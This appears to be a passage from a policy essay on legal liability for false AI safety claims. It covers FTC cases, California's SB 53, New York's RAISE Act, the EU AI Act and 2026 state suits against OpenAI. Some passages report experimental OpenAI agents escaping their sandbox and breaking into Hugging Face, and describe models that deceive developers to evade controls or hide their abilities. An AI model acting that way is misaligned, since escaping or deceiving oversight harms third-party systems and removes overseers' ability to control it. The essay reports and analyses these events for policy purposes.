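Regulators have already applied these rules to several companies that sold AI products. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the tool was right 53% of the time on general-purpose writing in independent testing. The FTC alleged that the company had relied on a model trained or adjusted only to classify academic text. The advertised figure might have been reasonable for student essays, but many customers wanted to check ordinary web pages. A developer could make the same mistake by testing its safeguards only in English and reporting the refusal rate as if it applied to every language.

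The FTC alleged that Workado's claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated, so it would not have had to prove the product's true accuracy to win. The FTC's proposed order in 2025 prohibited Workado from making claims about how well such products worked unless it had competent and reliable evidence at the time. The company also had to keep that evidence, which would make a later violation easier to prove.

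IntelliVision marketed its facial recognition software as among the most accurate available and free of racial and gender bias. The FTC alleged in December 2024 that the company lacked adequate evidence for this. It also challenged IntelliVision's claim that it had trained the software on millions of faces, because the images came from only about 100,000 people and the company had generated variants of them. A developer could similarly inflate a safety evaluation by turning 50 dangerous questions into 5,000 with small changes in wording. The FTC's settlement required IntelliVision to base future claims about accuracy or bias on competent testing and to record the tests' dates, methods and results.

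DoNotPay advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and warn past subscribers about the service's limits. The company had made a comparison that only testing could support, although it had not described any particular test. An AI developer makes a similar claim when it calls its model "as safe as any model on the market".

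The case closest to dangerous technology involves Evolv, whose scanners look for weapons at the entrances of schools, stadiums and hospitals. The FTC alleged that Evolv falsely claimed that its scanners would detect all weapons and that AI made them more accurate than metal detectors. Dori, a technology lawyer, quotes the FTC's argument in the complaint that the difference from metal detectors was "solely a marketing distinction", because the scanners responded only to metal.

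Under the proposed settlement of November 2024, Evolv may not misrepresent "testing, or the results of any testing". A regulator could put the same words in an order against an AI developer. But the FTC acted only after someone was hurt. In October 2022, according to its complaint, a school's scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that an attacker then used to stab a student. Staff made the scanner more sensitive, after which half of its alarms were false. The attack gave officials a good reason to look at Evolv's claims, though the FTC didn't need it to prove deception.

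Texas's settlement with Pieces Technologies didn't depend on proof that the company's software had harmed a patient. Pieces sold hospitals software that used generative AI to summarise patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000 (a hallucination is something the AI made up). The state's attorney general alleged in September 2024 that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied breaking the law and paid no penalty, but it agreed either to explain what such figures meant and how it calculated them, or to have an independent auditor check them.

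An error rate that low is very hard to substantiate. If reviewers check some number of summaries and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about three divided by that number. To support a claim of fewer than 1 in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. Checking 10,000 with the same result would support only a claim of fewer than 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times higher. Similarly, if a developer tries 1,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all, the model might still answer 3 in every 1,000, so an attacker might get an answer by asking repeatedly.

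The FTC has continued to bring such cases under President Trump. Mondaq (2026) counts more than a dozen in 2025 over exaggerated or invented AI abilities. But in December 2025 the FTC set aside an earlier order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that could produce detailed customer reviews from a few words. The FTC had accused Rytr in 2024 of giving people the means to deceive others. It set the order aside after the White House, in a plan, had told it to reconsider orders that burdened AI. The FTC said the original complaint hadn't alleged enough to show a violation and that the order unduly burdened innovation.

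The Rytr reversal only slightly weakens the argument for punishing false statements about safety tests. The complaint was about what customers might do with the tool, not about anything false that Rytr told them. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, opposed that case as a commissioner but supported the one against Evolv, and the FTC settled with Workado under his leadership. He seems much more comfortable punishing companies for false claims than for products that somebody could misuse. A developer might still notice that an FTC order can be set aside after a change of government.

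### A free first offence

Most of these companies paid nothing. According to Crowell & Moring, Workado's proposed order required no payment, and neither IntelliVision nor Pieces paid a fine. Evolv had to let certain schools cancel their contracts, which could have cost it some revenue. Under Section 5, the FTC generally cannot fine a company for its first deception.

For decades the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked federal courts for injunctions, and the courts often also ordered companies to give refunds or surrender their profits. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), which involved payday loans and a $1.27 billion award, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the provision the FTC had relied on authorised only injunctions, which left the agency with narrower ways to recover money.

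| Route | When the FTC can use it | What it can get |
|---|---|---|
| Order from the FTC | After a settlement or a trial before the agency | A ban on repeating the conduct |
| Injunction from a federal court | A company is breaking the law or is about to | A ban, but no refunds since *AMG Capital* |
| Court case after an FTC order | A reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent | Refunds for customers |
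| Penalty for breaking an order | The company is already under an order | Up to $53,088 per violation |
| Case under a specific FTC rule | A rule forbids the conduct; a penalty also requires that the company knew or should have known | Refunds, and up to $53,088 per violation |
| Penalty after a formal notice | The FTC established in an earlier contested case that the practice is illegal, and the company knew this | Up to $53,088 per violation |

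A deliberate lie about a weapons test might well count as dishonest, so customers could get refunds. But the FTC would have to win an administrative case before it could seek refunds in court, which could take years. Refunds would also be a poor deterrent if most customers had paid little or nothing for the model.

In the earlier worked example, a penalty of $60 million was enough to stop a developer from lying if regulators caught one lie in four. Under Section 5 alone, the fine for the first lie is usually zero. The developer would still face legal bills, bad publicity and perhaps the loss of some customers. These could deter a company that depends on its reputation for safety, but an obscure start-up with a deadline might lie anyway.

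A company already under an FTC order can face very large penalties for breaking it. Facebook paid no fine in 2012 when it settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of breaking the 2012 order. An AI developer could release many models in those seven years. Facebook's owner, now called Meta, is still under an FTC order, but that order covers privacy and wouldn't by itself make a false statement about a weapons test punishable.

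The FTC could shorten the wait by adopting a rule. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates* (2026) reports that the FTC has completed 14 enforcement actions and obtained more than $80 million for consumers since a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies took effect in 2024. A rule against false claims about AI safety tests could carry the same penalties, though writing one would take a long time and critics would call it a burden on innovation.

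Formal notices would be quicker. In 2023 the FTC sent them to almost 700 companies, mostly sellers of medicines and supplements, warning that they could face penalties for making claims without adequate evidence. It could send similar notices to AI developers, but a developer with good lawyers would dispute that old cases about pills and juice had established what counts as adequate evidence for claims about a model.

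### How privacy promises became enforceable

A safety framework is a voluntary promise, as the first privacy policies were. In the late 1990s no general federal law required American websites to protect users' data or even to say what they did with it. Many posted a privacy policy anyway, and the FTC began to treat a policy that a company didn't follow as a deceptive statement. In 1998 it accused GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages, of passing on users' details without permission after saying it wouldn't. GeoCities settled, as have most of the companies the FTC has pursued since.

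One of these early cases involved no known harm. Microsoft had promised strong security for Passport, a system that let people log in to several websites with one password. In 2002 the FTC alleged that Microsoft's protections didn't match its promises. The agency hadn't found a breach, and its chairman said it wouldn't wait for one before acting. Supporters of misstatement liability want almost exactly the same approach for AI models, with action against false safety claims before a catastrophe occurs.

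The FTC still brings such cases. In July 2026 the FTC, Utah and California sued Hims and Hers, an online health company. Five more states joined in November, Crowell & Moring reports. The complaint alleges that the company told customers it protected their privacy but shared sensitive health information with Meta, Snap and others.

Privacy cases also suggest a way to challenge a broken promise without proving that the company never meant to keep it. A privacy policy that stays on a website is a statement to each new visitor about what the company does now. If the company has stopped doing it, the policy is misleading, even if the company meant it when it was written. The same applies to a developer's statement that "Before every release, we test our models for biological risks." If the developer skips the test for one release and leaves the sentence online, the sentence becomes false.

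The comparison is weaker for promises about distant events. A promise to stop training if a model reaches a certain threshold doesn't describe a current practice until a model reaches it, and the developer could rewrite its framework the week before. The FTC has challenged companies that changed their privacy policies and applied the new terms to data they had already collected, because users had provided that data under the old terms. A customer who subscribes to a chatbot by the month hasn't given up anything comparable in return for a promise about future models. She might have a better complaint if she had signed a three-year contract because of the framework.

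Most privacy cases ended in settlements, so judges have had few chances to define the law's limits. A developer that fought an FTC case over breaking its safety framework would therefore raise a largely new legal question. Companies also learned to write long, carefully worded privacy policies with few firm promises, and developers could do the same with safety frameworks.

### The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and others

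The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI developers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* says the agency had opened the inquiry that summer to look at risks to consumers. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR, an independent research group that Anthropic and OpenAI have both used to analyse safety incidents.

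Accounts differ on how the FTC's inquiry began. According to Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, it began before OpenAI disclosed in July that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) instead traces it to a series of incidents that became public from July onwards. If Walker is right, something other than OpenAI's disclosure prompted the inquiry, but reports don't explain what.

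On 14 October the FTC sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the FTC asked for marketing materials, documents about security incidents and safeguards, and documents setting out the companies' privacy policies. Her source said that other AI organisations would receive demands later. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the two subpoenas to CBS News.

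The request for marketing materials connects the inquiry to misstatement liability, because an escaped model or a weak safeguard isn't deceptive in itself. If the FTC has both the advertisements and the incident reports, it can look for statements to customers that contradicted what the company knew. None of these reports on the inquiry mentions a request for system cards or safety evaluations by name, but documents about safeguards could easily include them.

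The FTC may also have in mind Section 5's ban on unfair practices, which are those that cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. This theory wouldn't require a false statement, so a developer couldn't avoid liability by saying less. But the FTC would have to show that serious injury was likely and weigh it against the technology's benefits, which is close to the argument about risk that a misstatement case avoids.

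On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency told Curi, for *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, without naming them. Anthropic told investors in share-offering documents published the same day that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the company warned in the filing of "disproportionate regulatory action" because of its position on safety.

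By 4 November the FTC had announced no formal action against either company and no date for the testimony, according to Infobae. OpenAI said it would cooperate constructively. The FTC can investigate a company without accusing it of breaking the law, and many investigations end without a case.

Ferguson's views make the outcome hard to predict. He has said that AI companies should answer for the harm their chatbots do. He has also accused them of trying to frighten Americans into supporting regulation that would keep out smaller competitors, Walker reports. According to Infobae, he said that reviews of the records showed AI systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. He might therefore be as interested in whether developers exaggerate the danger as in whether they hide it. Section 5 could also cover an exaggeration if it helped to sell the product. Developers might then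 worry about publishing frightening test results as well as reassuring ones, although accurate results should be safe to publish with a clear description of the method.

The FTC's independence is also in question. Congress designed it with five members, no more than three from one party. Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires* says the FTC now has two, both Republicans, after Trump dismissed its Democratic members in 2025. Ferguson also helps lead the president's Super Intelligence Force, which has ordered AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. With this much influence, the White House could press the FTC to pursue a developer the administration dislikes or spare one it favours. If developers expect their politics to matter more than their accuracy, the threat of an investigation will do less to deter false statements in system cards.

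### Who reads a system card?

A developer could argue that Section 5 doesn't apply to a system card. The card may run to hundreds of pages, most of which the general public couldn't understand, and the developer may have written it for researchers and governments. An ordinary chatbot user has probably never opened one, so it is hard to see how a statement in it could have misled her.

This argument is much weaker for business customers. According to Mondaq, many of the FTC's recent AI cases involved claims made to other businesses, and the agency applies the same rules on deception and evidence to those claims. IntelliVision and Evolv both sold to organisations. A bank or hospital may have staff who read system cards before it signs a contract, and they might reasonably rely on a sentence that a private customer would never see.

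A developer might also tell the public in a launch announcement that its model passed its safety tests, and link to the card for details. The FTC could then challenge the announcement and use the card to explain what it meant. A cloud company that resells the model might copy the claim onto its sales pages. In several recent cases, according to Mondaq, the FTC charged vendors that had supplied others with deceptive marketing material. It could try the same against a developer whose false test result appeared in a reseller's marketing, even if the developer had never spoken to the reseller's customers.

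Materiality is a harder problem. A school buys a weapons scanner to protect its pupils, so a false claim about the scanner's accuracy matters to the school. A bank that buys a chatbot has much less at stake in whether the chatbot was tested for giving help with pathogens. The FTC would start with a presumption that the claim was material, but the bank's purchasing manager could weaken the case by testifying that she considered only price and speed.

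The FTC would have a stronger case with customers who have their own reasons to care about safety testing. A government agency might refuse to buy a model that nobody had tested for dangerous abilities. A biology company might worry that its staff could misuse the model, or that its insurer would object. Any customer might fear that the authorities would suddenly order the developer to withdraw a dangerous model that the customer's business depended on. The FTC could ask developers for the questionnaires that large customers send before buying. If those customers regularly ask about safety evaluations, a developer would struggle to argue that nobody cared about the answers.

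## Silence as a way out, and laws that require disclosure

A developer that fears a penalty for false claims about its safety tests can make sure its claims are true, or make fewer or vaguer ones. It might cut the section on biology from its system card, or replace "outside experts spent three weeks trying to get weapons instructions out of the model" with "we work with a range of experts". It might soften "we will not release a model above this threshold" to "we may delay release". Each edit lowers the company's legal risk without making the model safer. Honest developers have a similar incentive because their lawyers worry about innocent mistakes, so the public could learn less about careful companies too.

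A developer may also lose fewer customers by staying silent than by admitting that nobody ran a test, because few customers will notice that a section is missing from a report.

### What companies do after investors sue

Accounting researchers have studied a similar problem in how lawsuits affect what listed companies tell investors. In *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk (2009) examined 827 class actions that investors filed between 1996 and 2005 over companies' disclosures. The companies gave investors less information after the lawsuits than before, apparently because they cut back on statements that somebody could later hold against them.

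Some of this fall may have had another cause. Investors usually sue after bad news, and a company in trouble may not want to make forecasts even if nobody sues it. Comparing sued companies with similar ones that weren't sued can only partly solve this problem.

In 1995, Congress protected listed companies' forecasts from many investor lawsuits. If fear of lawsuits had been keeping companies quiet, they should have made more forecasts afterwards. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson (2001) tested this in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms*, using 523 companies that made computers, software or medicines. In the first year after the change, more of these companies issued forecasts of their earnings or sales, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was larger at companies that had faced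 a higher risk of lawsuits, as one would expect if the law caused it. But the law covered every listed company at once, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison.

Both studies suggest that the objection is right about promises and predictions, but they offer less evidence about plain facts. A careful, honest forecast can still turn out to be wrong, so a company can fully protect itself only by not making one. But a developer that reports how many dangerous questions its model answered can protect itself by checking the number. Developers therefore might not cut both kinds of statement equally.

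Lawsuits can also push companies to disclose bad news. If a company hides it and the share price collapses when it comes out, investors may sue over the delay. That pressure is probably weaker for safety tests, because a bad result on a test of whether an AI model can help build weapons may never come out.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Developers can also weaken their promises openly. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

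Anthropic's explanation was that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world could become less safe.

There is no good evidence that Anthropic's lawyers wanted fewer promises on paper because of the California law, SB 53, which had begun to hold developers to their published frameworks only the month before. The argument about competitors would apply just as well without the law. The rewritten policy also introduced regular reports on risk, which a company trying to say as little as possible would be unlikely to volunteer. Anthropic had also supported SB 53 while legislators were considering it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for members of the state legislature.

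Misstatement liability can do very little about a change like this, whatever the motive. Anthropic didn't hide the change, and a customer who had chosen the company because of its pledge would have a complaint only if Anthropic kept advertising the pledge.

### Requiring developers to speak

The natural reply to the objection is to require companies to disclose certain things and to punish false disclosures. Securities law has done this for decades. The companies that Rogers and Van Buskirk studied could stop making forecasts, but they still had to file accounts and annual reports.

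SB 53 has applied the same idea to AI since January 2026. The law, available in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers any "frontier developer", a developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including how it decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what it does when one does, how it uses outside evaluators and how it manages the risk from models that only its own staff use. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

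By the time it releases a new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework, along with the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card. In an earlier example, a developer got an alarming result on a biological-weapons test and published a card that never mentioned biology. After *Macquarie*, investors might have no claim over that omission, but it would violate SB 53 if the test was part of the developer's framework.

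A developer may redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe and justify what it removed and keep the full version for five years. It also sends summaries of the risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps the summaries confidential.

### The ban on false statements

SB 53 prohibits every frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such a statement about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks.

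Securities law requires a connection with investors, and consumer-protection law requires one with customers. The wording of SB 53's ban requires neither, so it seems to cover even a false summary that a developer sends confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services.

The other weakness was materiality, since a developer could argue that a missing weapons test didn't matter to investors or customers. SB 53 doesn't specify whose decisions a statement must affect to be material. But the legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted the government and the public to have timely and accurate information, and a court could reasonably conclude that a statement is material if it matters to them.

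The law's definition of catastrophic risk narrows the ban. It covers only the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A false claim about a bioweapons test easily fits this definition, but a false claim that a model can't help human hackers shut down a power grid might not, because the definition covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

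Developers also have a defence, because the ban exempts statements that are made in good faith and reasonable in the situation. A sincere but careless statement is still illegal. If an analyst accidentally pastes an old test result into a system card, she has acted in good faith, but the exemption applies only if the developer was also reasonable in how it checked the card. This standard is close to the negligence standard in Section 17(a)(2) and more lenient than the FTC's rules. The statute doesn't specify which side has to prove good faith.

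The defence should make developers somewhat less afraid to publish, because a company that tests properly and describes its results carefully runs little risk under SB 53 if it turns out to be wrong.

### A million dollars and one prosecutor

The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation. The Assembly committee's analysis shows that an earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. To address opponents' concerns, the sponsors lowered it, added the good-faith defence and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

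If the same false sentence appears in a system card, on a website and in a letter to officials, a court applying a "per violation" penalty might count one violation or three. Even for three, the penalty would be at most $3 million, but it would take at least $60 million to stop the developer in the earlier worked example from lying.

Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty, so it may go unenforced if the office is busy or doesn't want to sue one of the state's biggest employers.

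The penalty clause also names only large developers. The table shows how this affects different kinds of conduct.

| What the developer does | Large frontier developer | Smaller frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes no results from its catastrophic-risk tests | Up to $1 million | Legal |
| Makes an unreasonable false claim about catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million | Illegal, but SB 53 sets no penalty |
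| Breaks its own framework without lying about it | Up to $1 million | Legal, since it doesn't need a framework |
| Follows a weak framework and reports this honestly | Legal | Legal |

Smaller developers escape, which is odd because the argument for misstatement liability is strongest for them. Few companies with revenue below $500 million can afford to train such a large model, but a well-funded start-up could. California might still use its general law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, which it invoked when it sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

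Developers can also stay silent about some alarming events. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but most of the incidents in the definition involve an injury or a catastrophe. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception significantly raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the incident fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement, according to Politico reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI disclosed it anyway. The following month it asked California to add rules to the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

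A law that compels speech also faces a constitutional objection. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and dealt with categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A developer could argue that SB 53 similarly forces it to give opinions on a controversial subject. California would answer that a test result is a plain fact about a product, and courts are much more willing to let governments require companies to disclose such facts. The duty to publish test results therefore seems more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than the duty to explain how the company thinks about catastrophic risk.

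### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous promise

SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so someone has to interpret that framework. OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking the law with this release, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

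The dispute was about one requirement in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sorts dangerous abilities into levels called High and Critical. If a model reaches High for cybersecurity, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer doesn't want, for instance by sabotaging research or hiding what it can do.) OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put the required safeguards in place.

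OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had recently realised its framework was "ambiguous". The company said it had meant to require the safeguards only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this autonomy, so it concluded that the requirement didn't apply.

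The framework mentions long-range autonomy next to the requirement, but in a column that explains why High cyber ability is dangerous. The column that lists the safeguards doesn't make autonomy a condition. The Midas Project's reading is therefore more natural, although a reader could think the safeguards were meant only for the danger described beside them. One outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, read the framework as requiring the safeguards for High cyber models, but added "probably".

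OpenAI's reading also depends on long-range autonomy, which it has trouble measuring. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test and had relied on substitutes, such as the model's performance on a set of computing tasks. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, agreed with the conclusion. The Midas Project replied that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

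OpenAI also couldn't easily argue that it had met the requirement anyway. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it wrote that this wouldn't be adequate protection against the risks of internal use.

The good-faith defence might help OpenAI less than one would expect, because it applies only to statements. SB 53 punishes a developer for making a false statement about compliance and, separately, for failing to comply. If OpenAI sincerely and reasonably believed its own reading, it could probably claim to have complied without being fined for the claim. But if a court decided that the framework required the safeguards, OpenAI could still be fined for not having them.

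A court would then have to decide how to interpret unclear wording. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and doing the same here would give developers a strong reason to write clearly. But courts also tend to narrowly interpret laws that impose penalties, which would favour OpenAI and encourage other developers to be vague.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. If nobody brings such a case, developers will in effect interpret their own frameworks.

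A related argument began in July over whether the model involved in the Hugging Face attack had already reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that critics, including the founder of the Midas Project, thought it had. At that level, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But the framework leaves the decision about whether a model has reached a level to "holistic judgment", informed by the Safety Advisory Group. When a framework leaves a decision to the company's own experts, the company can comply just by letting them decide. A prosecutor would have to show that the experts never really considered the matter or didn't believe their own conclusion.

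### Two frameworks at one company

In May 2026 OpenAI published another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices beyond what the law requires.

This arrangement could make OpenAI's more ambitious promises harder to enforce. The older document lists particular safeguards for a model with High cyber ability. The newer one promises "appropriate" safeguards but lists none for the equivalent level. It also says that OpenAI "may" seek advice from outside experts, although the use of outsiders is one of the ten matters SB 53 requires a framework to describe. A developer can evidently make a required disclosure without committing itself to much.

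OpenAI may have had an ordinary reason for the softer wording, because the document must also satisfy European rules. The attorney general could argue that the older framework still counts, because SB 53 defines a framework by its contents rather than by the company's choice of document, and OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices. Even if a court rejected that argument, a false statement about following the older framework could still be a false statement about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk.

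The Midas Project based its next complaints on the newer document. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* reports that in September 2026 the group accused OpenAI of leaving required information out of the system cards for GPT-5.6, released in July, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The Frontier Governance Framework describes risk tiers from 1 to 3. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI hadn't published a tier for either model or for the June preview of GPT-5.6.

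OpenAI rejected this interpretation and said it complied with California law. It had instead rated the models under its Preparedness Framework. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three versions of that model as High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI also rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity.

The missing tiers hardly matter for cyberattacks and biological weapons, because Tier 2 has almost the same definition as High, and Tier 3 almost the same as Critical. Anyone with both documents can match the tiers to the levels.

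The complaint is more serious for loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct a model or shut it down. The Preparedness Framework has no separate rating for this risk. OpenAI's documents on Astra discuss human control and describe a system that monitors for misaligned behaviour in real time. But the Midas Project says that without a rating, nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI applied the safeguards its own rules call for.

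It is still hard to say whether OpenAI broke its framework. OpenAI does not expressly promise in it to publish a tier for each model. The framework says that OpenAI uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". But it also says that OpenAI reviews the tiers for each type of risk before accepting the remaining risk, and SB 53 requires a summary of the results of such assessments. If OpenAI did assign Astra a tier for loss of control, the tier looks like a result that it should have disclosed. If it didn't, it would have to explain how it carried out the review. Someone with access to OpenAI's internal records could probably answer this quickly, but the public can't see them.

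### A weak plan, honestly followed

Suppose a large developer publishes a framework that requires three employees to discuss biological risk for an hour before each release and record whether they are worried. The company always holds the meeting, and each system card truthfully reports that three employees met for an hour and weren't worried, and that no outside evaluator took part.

This developer may well have complied with SB 53. The Assembly committee's analysis says the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A framework must describe how the company approaches industry best practices, but the company could write that it finds them too expensive. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that the law basically lets a company "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice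 and communicate honestly about it".

Disclosure would still put some pressure on the company. Journalists would make fun of the meeting, and a hospital or government agency might choose another supplier. A law requiring the company to describe its tests would also prevent it from hiding the weak plan behind a reassuring sentence. But as the worked example showed, the amount of business a company loses by being candid may be unrelated to how dangerous its model is.

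A developer can also weaken a good framework. It could remove a test in June because the test is expensive, publish the change with a short justification, and release a model in July without running the test. SB 53 requires a justification, but not a good one. The developer would face more legal risk if it removed the test because it already expected a bad result and then gave the public a different reason, since that could be a misleading statement about how it manages risk.

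New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has much the same gap. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The state attorney general can sue over missing reports or false statements for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The higher maximum for repeat violations is a modest improvement on SB 53, because a developer that has been fined once can't count on the next fine being as small. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* names Illinois as a third state that has adopted the same core elements, including published frameworks and incident reports.

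The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring the testing itself. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the serious risks they find. The developer with the one-hour meeting would probably be breaking this law even if it described the meeting accurately.

The European Commission can fine such a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently. The same maximum applies if the company gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times the most California could seek for a single violation.

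Because the rule includes the word "incomplete," a developer that answers the Commission's questions about biological testing and leaves out the worst result can't defend itself by pointing out that everything it wrote was true. But the rule covers only what a company supplies when the Commission asks. If officials never ask about a particular test, the developer can leave out the result without breaking the rule. A false sentence in a public system card isn't covered either, unless the company repeats it to the Commission.

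Europe's approach also requires officials to decide how much testing is enough, a problem the American laws mostly avoid. If officials ask for too little, a developer can meet the standard with a test that would miss the danger, and if they ask for the wrong test, the developer will spend money on it instead of a better one.

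## The 2026 state lawsuits against OpenAI

Apparently no case under SB 53's ban on false statements has reached a court yet. Ten states sued OpenAI under older laws in 2026, all alleging that it misled people about safety, and none has proved its case. California's suit comes closest to testing whether a company is liable for false statements about safety testing, because it concerns how OpenAI described experiments on its own models. Florida and the other eight states mostly accuse the company of harming people who used its chatbot, ChatGPT.

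### What California claims and wants

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued in San Francisco on 16 November. He claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove that a practice was fraudulent, the state has to show that it was likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. Private plaintiffs can sue under the UCL only if they have lost money or property.

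Bonta also claims OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that harms or endangers a whole community, such as polluting a river. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state says the damage that tests run this way could do to companies, public bodies and internet users outweighs their value to society.

The nuisance claim doesn't depend on anything OpenAI said, so a developer couldn't avoid a similar claim by staying silent about its tests. But the nuisance claim would be harder to decide, because a judge would have to work out how dangerous the testing was and how valuable it was. The deception claim mostly requires comparing what OpenAI said with what it did.

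The state wants injunctions, disgorgement, the return of any money OpenAI gained through unfair competition, and a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total penalty will depend on how the court counts violations. The complaint's title doesn't mention damages. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that the state also wants a court order to ensure that OpenAI develops and tests its models safely. That order could matter more than the money or an order to stop making misleading statements, since OpenAI could comply with the latter by deleting the statements.

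### The assurances and the evidence against them

In the introduction to its complaint, the California Attorney General's office summarises OpenAI's assurances in its own words. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the public that it ran its experiments "under strict control and with constant oversight", used appropriate safeguards throughout development, monitored its models robustly, and tested them in sandboxes (isolated computer systems) secure enough to stop them from breaking out and doing damage. OpenAI's original wording will matter a lot, because a statement such as "We watch every agent in real time" would help the state much more than "we take monitoring seriously".

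The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's experimental agents doesn't by itself prove that these assurances were false, because a company can truthfully describe its safeguards as strong and still have them fail.

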